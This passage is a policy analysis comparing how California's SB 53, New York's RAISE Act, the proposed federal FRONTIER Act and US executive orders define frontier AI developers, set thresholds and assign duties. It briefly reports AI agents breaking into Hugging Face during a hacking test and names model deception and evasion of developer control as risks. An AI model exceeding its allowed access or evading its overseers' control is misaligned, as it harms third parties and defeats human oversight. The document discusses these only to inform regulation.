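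- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, such as a textbook. It also excludes lawful federal government activity and does not count a fall in a company's share price as property damage.

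California's definition of catastrophic risk is much narrower than the AI Act's definition of systemic risk, which also covers effects on fundamental rights. If thousands of employers used the same biased model to screen applicants, the harm could be widespread, but it would not be a catastrophic risk in California. A million small frauds that together cost victims more than $1 billion would not count either, unless a court treated them as a single incident.

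#### The duties of each class

| Duty or sanction under SB 53 | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a basic transparency report when releasing a new frontier model | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | Yes | Yes |
| Make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Refrain from retaliating against safety staff who report dangers | Yes | Yes |
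| Publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk | No | Yes |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of assessments of risk from internal use | No | Yes |
| Give safety staff an anonymous internal reporting channel | No | Yes |
| Face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation | No | Yes |

The basic transparency report contains only the company's website, a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any restrictions on use. Most companies put this information on a product page anyway.

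A large frontier developer's main duty is to publish the framework, which must describe, among other things, how the company decides whether a model's capabilities are dangerous, what safeguards it applies, how it protects unreleased model weights and how it manages its own internal use of the model. The company, not the state, sets all of these standards, including the thresholds and safeguards, but it can be fined for failing to follow them once it has published them.

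Smaller frontier developers must report incidents and tell the truth about catastrophic risk, but the Act's civil penalty applies only to large frontier developers. An employee of a smaller developer can still sue over retaliation.

#### What legislators cut

SB 53 was stricter until a few weeks before Newsom signed it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), in its *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53*, lists the changes that legislators made to address opponents' concerns. The most important ones concerned scope and enforcement:

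| Subject | Earlier version | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue threshold for large developers | $100 million | $500 million |
| Foundation models below the compute threshold | Some included | Excluded |
| Changes to the definition of a covered developer | Attorney General could adjust it by regulation | Department of Technology recommends changes; legislature decides |
| Independent audits | Annual, from 2030 | None |
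| Maximum civil penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Whistleblower protection for contractors | Yes | No |

The audits would have tested whether companies followed their own safety protocols. Legislators had delayed them until 2030 to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow, according to an earlier analysis by the Assembly committee. Without audits, the state depends mostly on companies' own reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General to discover that a company has ignored its framework. The same round of amendments removed whistleblower protection from outside testers who work as contractors, although they might well notice such violations.

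The loss of the Attorney General's power matters because the working group had recommended a way to revise thresholds and even to replace the underlying measure. Under the final Act, the Department of Technology reviews the definitions each year and must consider factors similar to the group's three criteria, but it can only advise.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before California had settled on a revenue threshold. The bill's first version resembled SB 1047. In the New York State Senate's text, a frontier model had to be trained with more than 10^26 operations, at a compute cost that "exceeds one hundred million dollars". According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025), the main duties fell on large developers, meaning those that had trained at least one frontier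 model and had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for such models.

The New York bill also had a clause on knowledge distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. The smaller model can acquire many of the larger one's abilities with a fraction of the compute, so it may fall far below a threshold based on its own training. Under the clause, a model distilled from a frontier model was itself a frontier model if the compute for it cost more than $5 million. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, $5 million buys 5 × 10^24, so the clause lowered the threshold for distilled models to roughly a twentieth of the general one.

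This answered part of Newsom's objection about small models. It would have covered a small model whose abilities came from a frontier model, but not one that a company trained from scratch.

The bill also went further than SB 53 in other ways. It prohibited developers from deploying a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to Wikipedia's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

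Technology companies pressed for changes (Andrews, *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act on 19 December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would rewrite much of it through what New York calls a chapter amendment. For a few months, the statute still contained the old cost tests, although everyone expected legislators to remove them. Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

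The amendment, published by the New York State Senate, copies SB 53's definitions of a frontier model and a large frontier developer almost word for word. Hochul presented it as a "unified benchmark" for the two states. It removes the cost tests, the distillation clause and the ban on deploying unreasonably risky models. A distilled model now counts as a frontier model only if it passes 10^26 operations on its own.

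Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* finds that most of the duties match as well, including the framework and the transparency report. New York's law covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and it exempts accredited universities for academic research. It lacks whistleblower protections and sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents than California's law does. Its maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee the law and can issue rules.

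New York also requires large frontier developers to register. They must file a statement of who owns them, renew it every two years and pay a share of the office's costs. The office will publish a list of the companies that have filed. California has no such list. The list partly addresses the working group's concern about verification, because outsiders will be able to see which companies accept that the law covers them and ask about any that are missing.

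### Illinois and Utah

Illinois legislators adopted most of this design in SB 315. The bill was awaiting the governor's signature when the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* grouped it with the California and New York laws. Like SB 53, it includes safety frameworks, transparency reports, incident reporting and whistleblower protections. It adds annual independent audits from 2028, two years earlier than the audits California's legislators had planned and then dropped.

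Utah's failed HB 286 used the same two thresholds for its heaviest duties. This narrow scope did not win over the White House, which called the bill "unfixable".

### The case for the design

Supporters of SB 53 argue that it places light duties on companies that can easily bear them. A company knows its revenue from its accounts and its training compute from its own planning, so it can usually tell in advance whether the law will apply. Unlike the AI Act, SB 53 doesn't require anyone to decide whether a model is "among the most advanced". A start-up that builds an app on someone else's model has no duties under SB 53.

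The duties also follow what leading companies already do. Anthropic, which supported the bill, wrote to legislators that it, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft already published safety frameworks or similar documents. It argued that a legal duty was still useful because competition could tempt companies to cut back on voluntary safety work and disclosure. Anthropic had something to gain, since the law would bind its rivals to practices it had already adopted. But that interest does not undermine the argument, because the only company to publish unflattering test results may lose customers to one that publishes nothing.

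The lighter duties also weaken Newsom's objections to SB 1047. A law that mostly requires disclosure hardly burdens "basic functions", because a company can release a model for any lawful purpose once it has published the documents. Incident reports and risk assessments should also supply some of the evidence he found missing. His point about small models still stands. Legislators conceded in SB 53's opening findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future, and that the state may then need another law.

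### Objections and replies

#### Model risk or company size

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, CCIA and TechNet, argued in a joint letter that the bill "should focus on model risk, not developer size". They cited DeepSeek as proof that a small company can build a powerful model, and quoted the working group's warning against generic developer-level thresholds.

The warning applies only in part to SB 53. The group worried that a revenue test would catch large companies that merely experiment with AI, but revenue matters under SB 53 only after a company has passed 10^26 operations. A supermarket chain with billions in sales and a small language model has no duties under it. The group also worried that such tests would miss small companies with powerful models, and that concern still applies. However, the trade groups overstated it when they wrote that the bill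 covered only developers with at least $500 million in revenue, because smaller frontier developers still have the basic duties.

The same groups objected that if another company modifies a frontier model and it then causes harm, the original developer may know little about what happened. New York made a small concession. Under the agreement that Hochul set out when she signed the RAISE Act, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), a developer that reports an incident with a model that an unaffiliated company modified may describe the limits of its knowledge.

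#### The regulatory cliff

Suppose two companies each train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, and one had revenue of $495 million last year while the other had $505 million. The models may be equally dangerous, but only the second company has to publish a framework and risk a fine for breaking it. If the first company's revenue reaches $510 million this year, it takes on the full set of duties next January, since the Act provides no transition period. A company could avoid the law altogether by stopping training at 9.9 × 10^25 operations.

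Frontier developers below the $500 million revenue threshold already publish transparency reports and report incidents, so crossing it adds fewer duties than it otherwise would. For a company just over the threshold, the maximum fine for one violation is 0.2% of revenue, and writing a framework costs little compared with training a frontier model. A company seems unlikely to turn down sales or weaken its best model to avoid these costs. The jump in duties would matter more if legislators attached heavier ones to the same thresholds, as Illinois does with audits.

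But small fines are also a weak deterrent. A $1 million fine is a smaller share of revenue for a larger company, and the companies with the most powerful models tend to have revenue far above the threshold. The trade groups instead complained that the state could fine a company $1 million for a paperwork error, and asked for at least 60 days to correct mistakes. The Act does tie the fine to the severity of the violation.

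#### Capable developers with little revenue

The objection that SB 53 addresses least well concerns laboratories funded by investors, which can raise billions and train a frontier model while selling nothing for years. The blog post *Congress moves at tech pace* calls this the "Ilya loophole", apparently after Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI to found his own laboratory. The post was discussing an early federal draft that relied on revenue alone and would have imposed no duties on such a company.

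The loophole is smaller in California because the company would still be a frontier developer, so it would have to publish the basic report and disclose serious incidents. But it would not need a safety framework and could not be fined under the Act. It also would not have to tell the state about risks from internal use, even though that is where the risk would lie if the company had no customers.

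In SB 53's findings, legislators justified the revenue test as a way to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". But a company without revenue may still be large and at the frontier. At the prices assumed in SB 1047, 10^26 operations cost around $100 million, and a company that can afford that can also afford to have a safety framework written. Spending is therefore a better sign than revenue of whether a frontier developer can afford to comply.

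The first version of New York's RAISE Act set a threshold of $100 million in total compute costs, which would have covered a laboratory with no customers. Legislators dropped this test to match California. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would also consider a company's spending on AI development, along with its revenue.

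## The case for regulating the developer instead of the model

A law could also define its scope by company instead of by model, covering any company that spends enough on developing AI. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) makes the main case for this approach, known as developer-based or entity-based regulation. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published the paper in July 2025, a year before members of the US House introduced a bill that partly adopts the idea.

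Ball and Ramakrishnan want a company's characteristics, such as its annual research spending, to decide whether the law applies. They also want the duties to cover all of the company's risky activities, including those that involve no particular model. A legislature could accept either proposal without the other. Ball and Ramakrishnan would give a smaller role to rules on how people use AI, because a model that deceives people probably learned to do so in training, and its users can seldom detect or correct the behavior.

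### Risks that no single model carries

A rule about how developers handle their models would not cover a foreign government stealing a much better training method from a developer. No model would have leaked, but the government could use the method to build powerful models of its own. The rule also would not cover a developer that fails to vet a new employee who then sabotages its safety systems, or one that quietly abolishes an internal check on such risks.

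Other risks arise when models work together. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer whose most capable agent lacks dangerous biological knowledge, but who also has a much weaker model with that knowledge. The two could be dangerous in combination even if neither is alone. Hundreds of small models working in parallel may also be as dangerous as one large model, even though each took little compute to train. A fault can also spread through a company, for example if the company relies on a flawed model to build its next models or monitor its own security.

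The paper compares AI developers with banks. US drug rules apply to each product because a manufacturer's later actions rarely make a pill riskier once it has left the factory. A failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight, so much of US financial regulation applies to the institution. A widely used AI system resembles the financial product because its developer has to keep defending it against new attacks.

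These examples support broad duties, but they do not settle which companies a law should cover. California's SB 53 has a trigger based on a model's training compute, yet it also requires large developers to explain how they protect unreleased weights and manage internal use. Legislators could add duties to vet staff or protect trade secrets without changing that trigger. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a law with a model-based trigger and company-wide duties would bring many of the same benefits. Their case for a spending trigger therefore depends on whether spending is a better measure than compute.

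### Spending as a trigger

"Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance" includes a sample clause covering anyone who spent more than $1 billion in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one, on developing broadly capable AI models. The figure is only an illustration, and the paper also presents a test based on computing costs alone as an option to consider.

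Proponents of a trigger based on a developer's spending expect it to need less frequent revision than one based on compute, because the companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models. In September 2024, about two weeks before Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI released a preview of its o1 model and a much smaller version, o1-mini. The small model outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, but SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered it. A spending test would cover OpenAI whichever model it released. Legislators, most of whom are not AI specialists, can also follow a company's budget more easily than its training methods.

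Compute is also becoming harder to define. If a training run fails and restarts from an earlier point, a law has to specify whether the repeated work counts. If a model keeps learning after release, the law has to separate training from ordinary use. Ball and Ramakrishnan also describe a frontier model that discovers a more efficient design, which the developer then uses to train a new model below the threshold. Legislators would have to decide whether the new model should be regulated because its design came partly from a regulated model. The European Commission answered some questions like these in its guidelines of the same month, but each US state could answer them differently.

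A high spending threshold would spare start-ups and let regulators concentrate on a few companies. It would also avoid a problem with triggers based on dangerous capabilities. A developer that is regulated only when it finds such a capability has a reason not to look for one.

The claim that spending is steadier is a prediction, and the paper gives no figures on how fast frontier developers' budgets have grown. If those budgets grow as quickly as training runs, a $1 billion threshold will soon cover companies well behind the leaders, and someone will have to raise it.

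A spending test could also miss dangerous models if developers find cheap ways to build them. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that reliance on ever larger training runs made frontier AI relatively transparent, predictable and centralised, because regulators could track the scarce chips and energy that developers needed. A spending test depends on the same centralisation.

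Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that if models well behind the frontier could help many people make biological weapons, developer-based regulation would still be necessary but might not be enough. They admit that they "do not have any very good answer" for how to regulate those models. Strict limits on possessing powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international coordination. They are more confident about investing heavily in making critical infrastructure resilient to attack. Newsom's objection about small models therefore applies to their proposal as much as to SB 1047.

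They also take no position on how strict the duties should be. Duties triggered by spending could range from basic disclosure to the constant inspections that nuclear plants face.

### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

According to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026, turning one part of their earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, into a bill. The House referred it to two committees the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026), and it remains a proposal.

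The table lists the three tiers in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as the sponsors published it. A company in a higher tier also has all the duties of the lower tiers.

| Tier | Which developers it covers | Main duties it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any that has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new or substantially modified frontier model by the time of deployment; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
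| Large frontier developer | Frontier developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risk; hire an independent auditor every year; register and pay fees; report on risks from internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | Frontier developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Retain a licensed verification organisation that assesses the company continuously and reports at least every six months |

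The company adds its affiliates' revenue and spending to its own and repeats the calculation on the first day of each month. A laboratory that spends about $28 million a month reaches $1 billion over the 36 months. Once the law is fully in operation, a company that enters a higher tier has 90 days to comply.

Under SB 53, each company sets its own standards. The federal bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would set minimum requirements for the frameworks and license the verification organisations.

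A large developer's auditor checks whether the company followed its own framework, while the verification organisation judges whether the framework and the company's practices are good enough. The bill's standard is that a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. A company that followed a weak framework could therefore pass the audit and still get a poor assessment. It would then have 14 days to explain in writing how it will carry out the recommended changes, and the Under Secretary's regulations would determine when such changes become mandatory.

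The bill's fines also apply to more developers than those in California's SB 53, which cover only large frontier developers. Under the bill, any frontier developer, including one in the lowest tier, could pay up to $1 million per violation. Each day counts as a separate violation, so a company that published a required report 30 days late could owe as much as $30 million.

The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model in an emergency, and it would displace some state laws.

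### Which companies the tests would catch

Suppose a laboratory has trained a frontier model, earned $100 million and spent $2 billion on AI development over the past 36 months. In California it has only the basic duties, because its revenue is far below SB 53's threshold of $500 million a year. Under the federal bill it is a large frontier developer, so it needs a framework and an annual audit, and it must register with the Under Secretary.

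The table compares this laboratory, company A, with three other hypothetical companies. All the amounts are totals over 36 months, spread evenly.

| Company | Revenue | AI development spending | Has a model above 10^26? | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: laboratory with some sales | $100 million | $2 billion | Yes | Frontier developer | Large | Not covered |
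| B: laboratory with no sales | None | $12 billion | Yes | Frontier developer | Frontier developer | Covered |
| C: conglomerate with one AI project | $60 billion | $400 million | Yes | Large | Frontier developer | Not covered |
| D: company with many smaller models | $30 billion | $15 billion | No | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |

The bill narrows the gap for laboratories funded by investors but does not close it, as company B shows. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes the upper tiers as "keyed to AI-related development expenditures", but a company must also pass the revenue test. Company B has no duty to write a framework until its revenue passes $50 million, however much it spends. The same problem arises higher up, where a laboratory with $4 billion in revenue and $30 billion in spending would not need a verification organisation.

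The lower revenue test has no clear purpose, since a company that has spent $1 billion on AI can afford an auditor whether or not it has customers. If legislators removed the test, company B would count as a large frontier developer and the small firms would still be outside the tier.

The bill treats company C more leniently than California does because the company's one project costs far less than $1 billion. The spending test is therefore better than a revenue test at addressing the California working group's worry about large companies that only experiment with AI.

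### How to count the money

The bill counts money that a company pays or owes for AI "development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security, or evaluation". It does not mention the cost of running a finished model for customers, and companies often use the same chips for development and for serving customers. Suppose a laboratory spends $1.5 billion on a data centre. If it attributes 60% of the cost to development, the total is $900 million, which is below the threshold for large developers, but at 70% the total is $1.05 billion, which is above it. The bill gives no method for dividing the cost, and none of the rules it requires or allows the Under Secretary to write covers this.

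Buying and renting chips also seem to count differently. A company that buys chips apparently adds the full price to its total when it pays, however it treats the purchase in its accounts. After 36 months the purchase no longer counts, even if the company still trains models on those chips. A company that rents the same chips adds the rent to its total every month.

The sample clause in the Carnegie paper counts only work on broadly capable models. The bill counts spending on any kind of artificial intelligence, so a carmaker that had trained one frontier model would also have to count its spending on self-driving cars.

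Outsiders would find these totals hard to check. Only companies in the large tier have to register, and their registration statements cover owners and addresses but not spending. The annual audit starts only after a company accepts that it is in the tier, and the audit concerns the framework. A company that wrongly concluded it had spent $950 million might therefore go unnoticed unless an employee spoke up or the government sued. Revenue is easier to verify because it is a standard figure in company accounts.

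The bill also counts only past spending, whereas the sample clause includes a company's planned spending for the current year. Under the bill, a new laboratory could spend $900 million on its first frontier model and finish it before it had to write a framework.

#### Affiliates and drafting errors

A company might try to stay below the threshold by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that US law already has ways to treat related companies as one, such as the common-control tests in banking. They also think evasion would be obvious in an industry with so few leading companies.

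That reply requires a sound definition of an affiliate, but the one in the U.S. House of Representatives bill covers control "through an intermediary" without mentioning direct control. Suppose a technology group directly owns a laboratory that has spent $2 billion and has no revenue. Under a literal reading, the group is not an affiliate, so its revenue does not count and the laboratory is not a large frontier developer. If the group owned the laboratory through a holding company, its revenue would count. The drafters presumably meant to include both kinds of control.

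The sponsors' copy, dated the day before introduction, also contains faulty cross-references. It defines a frontier developer by the compute threshold in "subsection (l)", but the definitions are numbered 1 to 22. The threshold is in definition 12, and *l* is the twelfth letter of the alphabet. The clauses on modifications and on raising the thresholds have the same fault, and their letters also match the right numbers. Somebody probably switched the definitions from letters to numbers late and forgot to update the references. A court could work out the intended meaning, but Congress should correct the error because the bill's whole scope depends on that definition.

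### Start-ups and foreign developers

Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, said the bill would focus on the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models, not on start-ups (Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)). The wording leaves some doubt about whether the bill would cover start-ups that modify other companies' models.

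Suppose a start-up downloads an open model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train and fine-tunes it with a tiny amount of compute. The bill counts the original training as well as later fine-tuning, so the modified model is still above the threshold for a frontier model. The bill requires only that the company "has trained" such a model, which might include fine-tuning one, whereas SB 53 requires that the developer itself have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 operations. If fine-tuning counts as training under the bill, the start-up would have to publish reports and could face the same daily fines as a company that trained a model from scratch. A trigger based on spending alone would clearly exclude the start-up.

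The bill covers foreign companies that operate in US interstate or foreign commerce, for example by selling access to a model in the United States. But it counts development spending only if the company pays or owes it in such commerce. A Chinese laboratory that paid engineers and rented chips in China could argue that most of its costs do not count. It might then stay in the lowest tier while an American rival with the same budget was in the highest. Congress could avoid this by counting worldwide spending for any developer that offers a frontier model in the United States.

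### A developer-based law with a compute gate

Franklin also said that the bill ties coverage to research and development investment. This is true only of the upper two tiers. A company's spending matters only if the company has trained or begun to train a model with more than 10^26 operations. Company D in the table has spent $15 billion and has no duties, even if it combines hundreds of smaller models into a powerful system. Developers and regulators would still have to answer the difficult questions about what counts as training compute.

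Ball and Ramakrishnan considered this kind of combination, such as a law for companies that have trained a model above 10^26 operations and spend a certain amount each year. They thought a law triggered partly by a model but imposing duties on the whole company could be a sensible intermediate step, although it would keep some of the drawbacks of measuring models.

The bill's duties, too, cover both models and developers. The framework applies to each of a company's frontier models, and the definition of catastrophic risk requires an incident involving such a model. Developers must report stolen model weights as a critical safety incident, but the definition of such an incident does not mention a stolen training method, the paper's first example of a risk outside any model. However, auditors must examine a large developer's internal controls, and verification organisations must assess a very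 large developer's governance.

Reports to the public depend on whether a model is new or substantially modified. Ball and Ramakrishnan expected this distinction to cause trouble. Developers constantly adjust and recombine their models, so it is often unclear when one becomes a new model. The bill gives the Under Secretary 180 days to write criteria for substantial modification. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have companies disclose new capabilities at regular intervals and whenever they make a decision that could greatly increase capability or risk. The assessments of very large developers come closest to this, because they are due at least every six months whether or not the company has released anything.

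## The case against a special legal category for frontier models

Every scope clause described so far covers some harmless models and misses some dangerous ones. Some critics conclude that the law should regulate what people do with AI and the harm they cause, whichever model they use, and should not define frontier models at all. Since January 2025 the US federal executive branch has come closer to following this advice than the EU, California or New York, so its record is the main practical test of the idea.

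### Regulating uses and harms

Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, argued against SB 1047 in his newsletter *The Batch* in June 2024. He wrote that an electric motor is a technology that a manufacturer can put in a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. Those products need very different rules. A general safety rule for motors would be too strict for the blender and would do little about the bomb.

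The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply similar reasoning to misuse in their essay *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). A persuasive email drafted by a model may have the same text whether the sender is a marketer or a fraudster, so the model cannot distinguish the two uses. They differ in who receives the email and where its links lead. An email filter can check the links, and it also stops fraudsters who use an unregulated model or write their own emails.

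Much of the law already works this way. In June 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to prepare for AI-enabled hacking and told the Attorney General to prioritise existing laws on identity fraud, computer intrusion and wire fraud. These laws apply regardless of how much compute went into the defendant's model. Consumer law is similarly general. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson has opened an investigation into possible unfair or deceptive practices at several leading AI companies, according to the law firm Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

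Technical definitions also become outdated when a small model such as o1-mini outperforms larger ones, whereas a law against fraud needs no amendment. Governor Newsom made a similar argument when he complained that SB 1047 ignored how people used a model, although he later signed SB 53.

A special category may also burden research and open models. A company that publishes a model's weights can't see who uses them or take them back, so any duty to keep controlling the model discourages publication. Large companies can pay for compliance more easily than their smaller rivals, and Ferguson has warned against letting them use safety concerns to lobby for rules that protect them from competition. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, worries more about the government. If officials must approve a model before its developer can earn anything from it, they can demand concessions,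 including over what the model may output.

The concern about research applies less to the US state laws than to the EU's. Few university laboratories can spend the roughly $100 million that 10^26 operations cost at the prices assumed in SB 1047, while the EU's lower tier starts at about a thousandth of that compute. The concern applies more to the FRONTIER Act, whose wording might cover a start-up that fine-tunes someone else's open model.

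Federal officials base their case mostly on competition with China. Trump wrote in his December 2025 order against state AI laws that US companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation" (Federal Register, 2025). The legislative framework that the White House (2026) sent to Congress proposes no new regulatory bodies. The vice president has defended working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, 2026). Victoria Espinel, chief executive of the Business Software Alliance, an industry body, welcomed the June 2026 order as a "voluntary and phased approach" (quoted in TechTarget, *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review*, 2026).

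#### Where existing law falls short

The argument is strongest for ordinary harms such as fraud or discrimination, where a victim can identify the wrongdoer and a court can award damages. It is weaker for catastrophes. Suppose a company with $5 billion in assets carelessly releases a model that contributes to $100 billion of damage. Even if the victims win every case, they can recover at most 5% of their losses. The company therefore has less reason to be careful than the possible damage justifies. The victims would also need evidence of what the company knew, and without reporting duties that evidence may stay inside the company or never be recorded.

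AI agents raise a further difficulty because they may commit harmful acts that no person directed. In July 2026 a large number of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that they did so during a test of their hacking abilities. A defender of use-based law can answer that OpenAI was itself the user and owed Hugging Face reasonable care, which may be enough for a civil claim. But the main federal crime of computer intrusion requires knowledge or intent, and prosecutors would struggle to prove either if nobody at the company planned the attack.

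Protecting the targets gives defenders a better answer. The June order also set up a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, in which the government and companies find software vulnerabilities and distribute patches. A patched hospital network is safer from every attacker, including one who uses a stolen or foreign model that no US developer law could control. This approach works well against hacking but less well against a biological weapon, because nobody can protect a whole population within weeks.

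### What the federal executive did

The table compares three federal instruments with the approach of the United Kingdom, which also has no frontier statute.

| Instrument | How it identifies the models | What it can compel from developers |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 to January 2025 | More than 10^26 training operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Reports on training, security and test results |
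| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | A classified test of hacking ability | Nothing |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | "Frontier models", with no definition | Nothing |
| UK approach | No legal definition; a state institute tests leading models | Nothing specific to frontier models |

#### Executive Order 14110

President Biden's order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), created a special category called the "dual-use foundation model." It covered broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, such as helping a novice make a chemical or biological weapon. Models that met this definition were included even if they had safeguards.

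A company could hardly apply that definition before training a model, so Biden also set interim compute thresholds and let the Secretary of Commerce replace them. The threshold for biological models was a thousandth of the general one, which partly addressed the concern that a small, specialised model could be as dangerous as a large general one.

Biden's order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president demand information from industry. Companies had to report their training plans, how they protected model weights, and the results of adversarial tests. The government could not use the order to block a release or require a safeguard. President Trump rescinded it on his first day in office, in an order whose title described such actions as "harmful". Biden's order lasted less than 15 months, too short to show whether the reporting rule was useful or burdensome.

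#### The voluntary reviews of June 2026

Trump nearly abandoned his executive order on AI. In late May the White House invited AI executives to a signing ceremony, then cancelled it after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and former White House AI adviser David Sacks lobbied against the draft overnight. Sacks reportedly dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted" (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). Trump signed a nearly identical text on 2 June.

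*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order published in the Federal Register, concerns "covered frontier models" but lets the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models qualify. It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability and a voluntary process for reviewing models. A developer that takes part can ask whether its model qualifies and give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The order rules out any mandatory licence.

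A capability test can identify a small model that hacks well, which a compute threshold could miss. But this test measures only hacking ability, so it could miss a model that is excellent at designing pathogens but poor at hacking. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies other possible gaps, including developers that decline to take part and reviews too short to find the risks.

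Within ten days of the signing, the administration was using compulsion anyway. On 12 June it forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most powerful models, according to Lee's *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026). It did so through export controls, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed in a letter described in Axios' *AI+ Government*. The shutdown lasted 19 days. Later that month, the administration pressured OpenAI into limiting the first release of GPT-5.6 to government-vetted organisations. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI objected to making such a process the long-term default.

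Critics on the right and left both concluded that the Trump administration's reviews amount to mandatory licensing. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, describes an involuntary system of licensing. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, calls the reviews voluntary "in name only". No statute plainly allowed the administration to create such a system. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that a mandatory permit system would need authority from Congress, which the administration did not claim in the June order.

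The White House finalised its review process by early August and has kept it confidential. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or say who took part, although OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that his company submitted its Astra model. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports that smaller laboratories have complained about the secrecy. Their complaint is reasonable, since a company left out of the process cannot plan for a rule it has not seen. In October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, still found it unclear which models the process covered.

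The government therefore ended up with a special category for frontier models, but nobody outside government can read the definition. Supporters of use-based law can fairly say that the government abandoned their approach rather than tested it, and that the pressure on Anthropic and OpenAI is what the James Madison Institute feared. Still, an administration openly hostile to regulation concluded within weeks that it could not wait for someone to misuse these models. If officials will intervene before release anyway, companies are better off with a published definition. De Mooy (2026) points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that export rules have long combined public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, with secret methods of assessment. Officials could do the same for AI by publishing a compute or capability threshold and keeping the tests classified.

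#### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended but did not sign, according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

Each signatory promised internal controls on dangers such as hacking and biological threats, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the work. The auditor assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended" (quoted in The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). A company could therefore pass with weak controls that work as designed. The FRONTIER Act's verification organisations are meant to close this gap for the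 largest developers.

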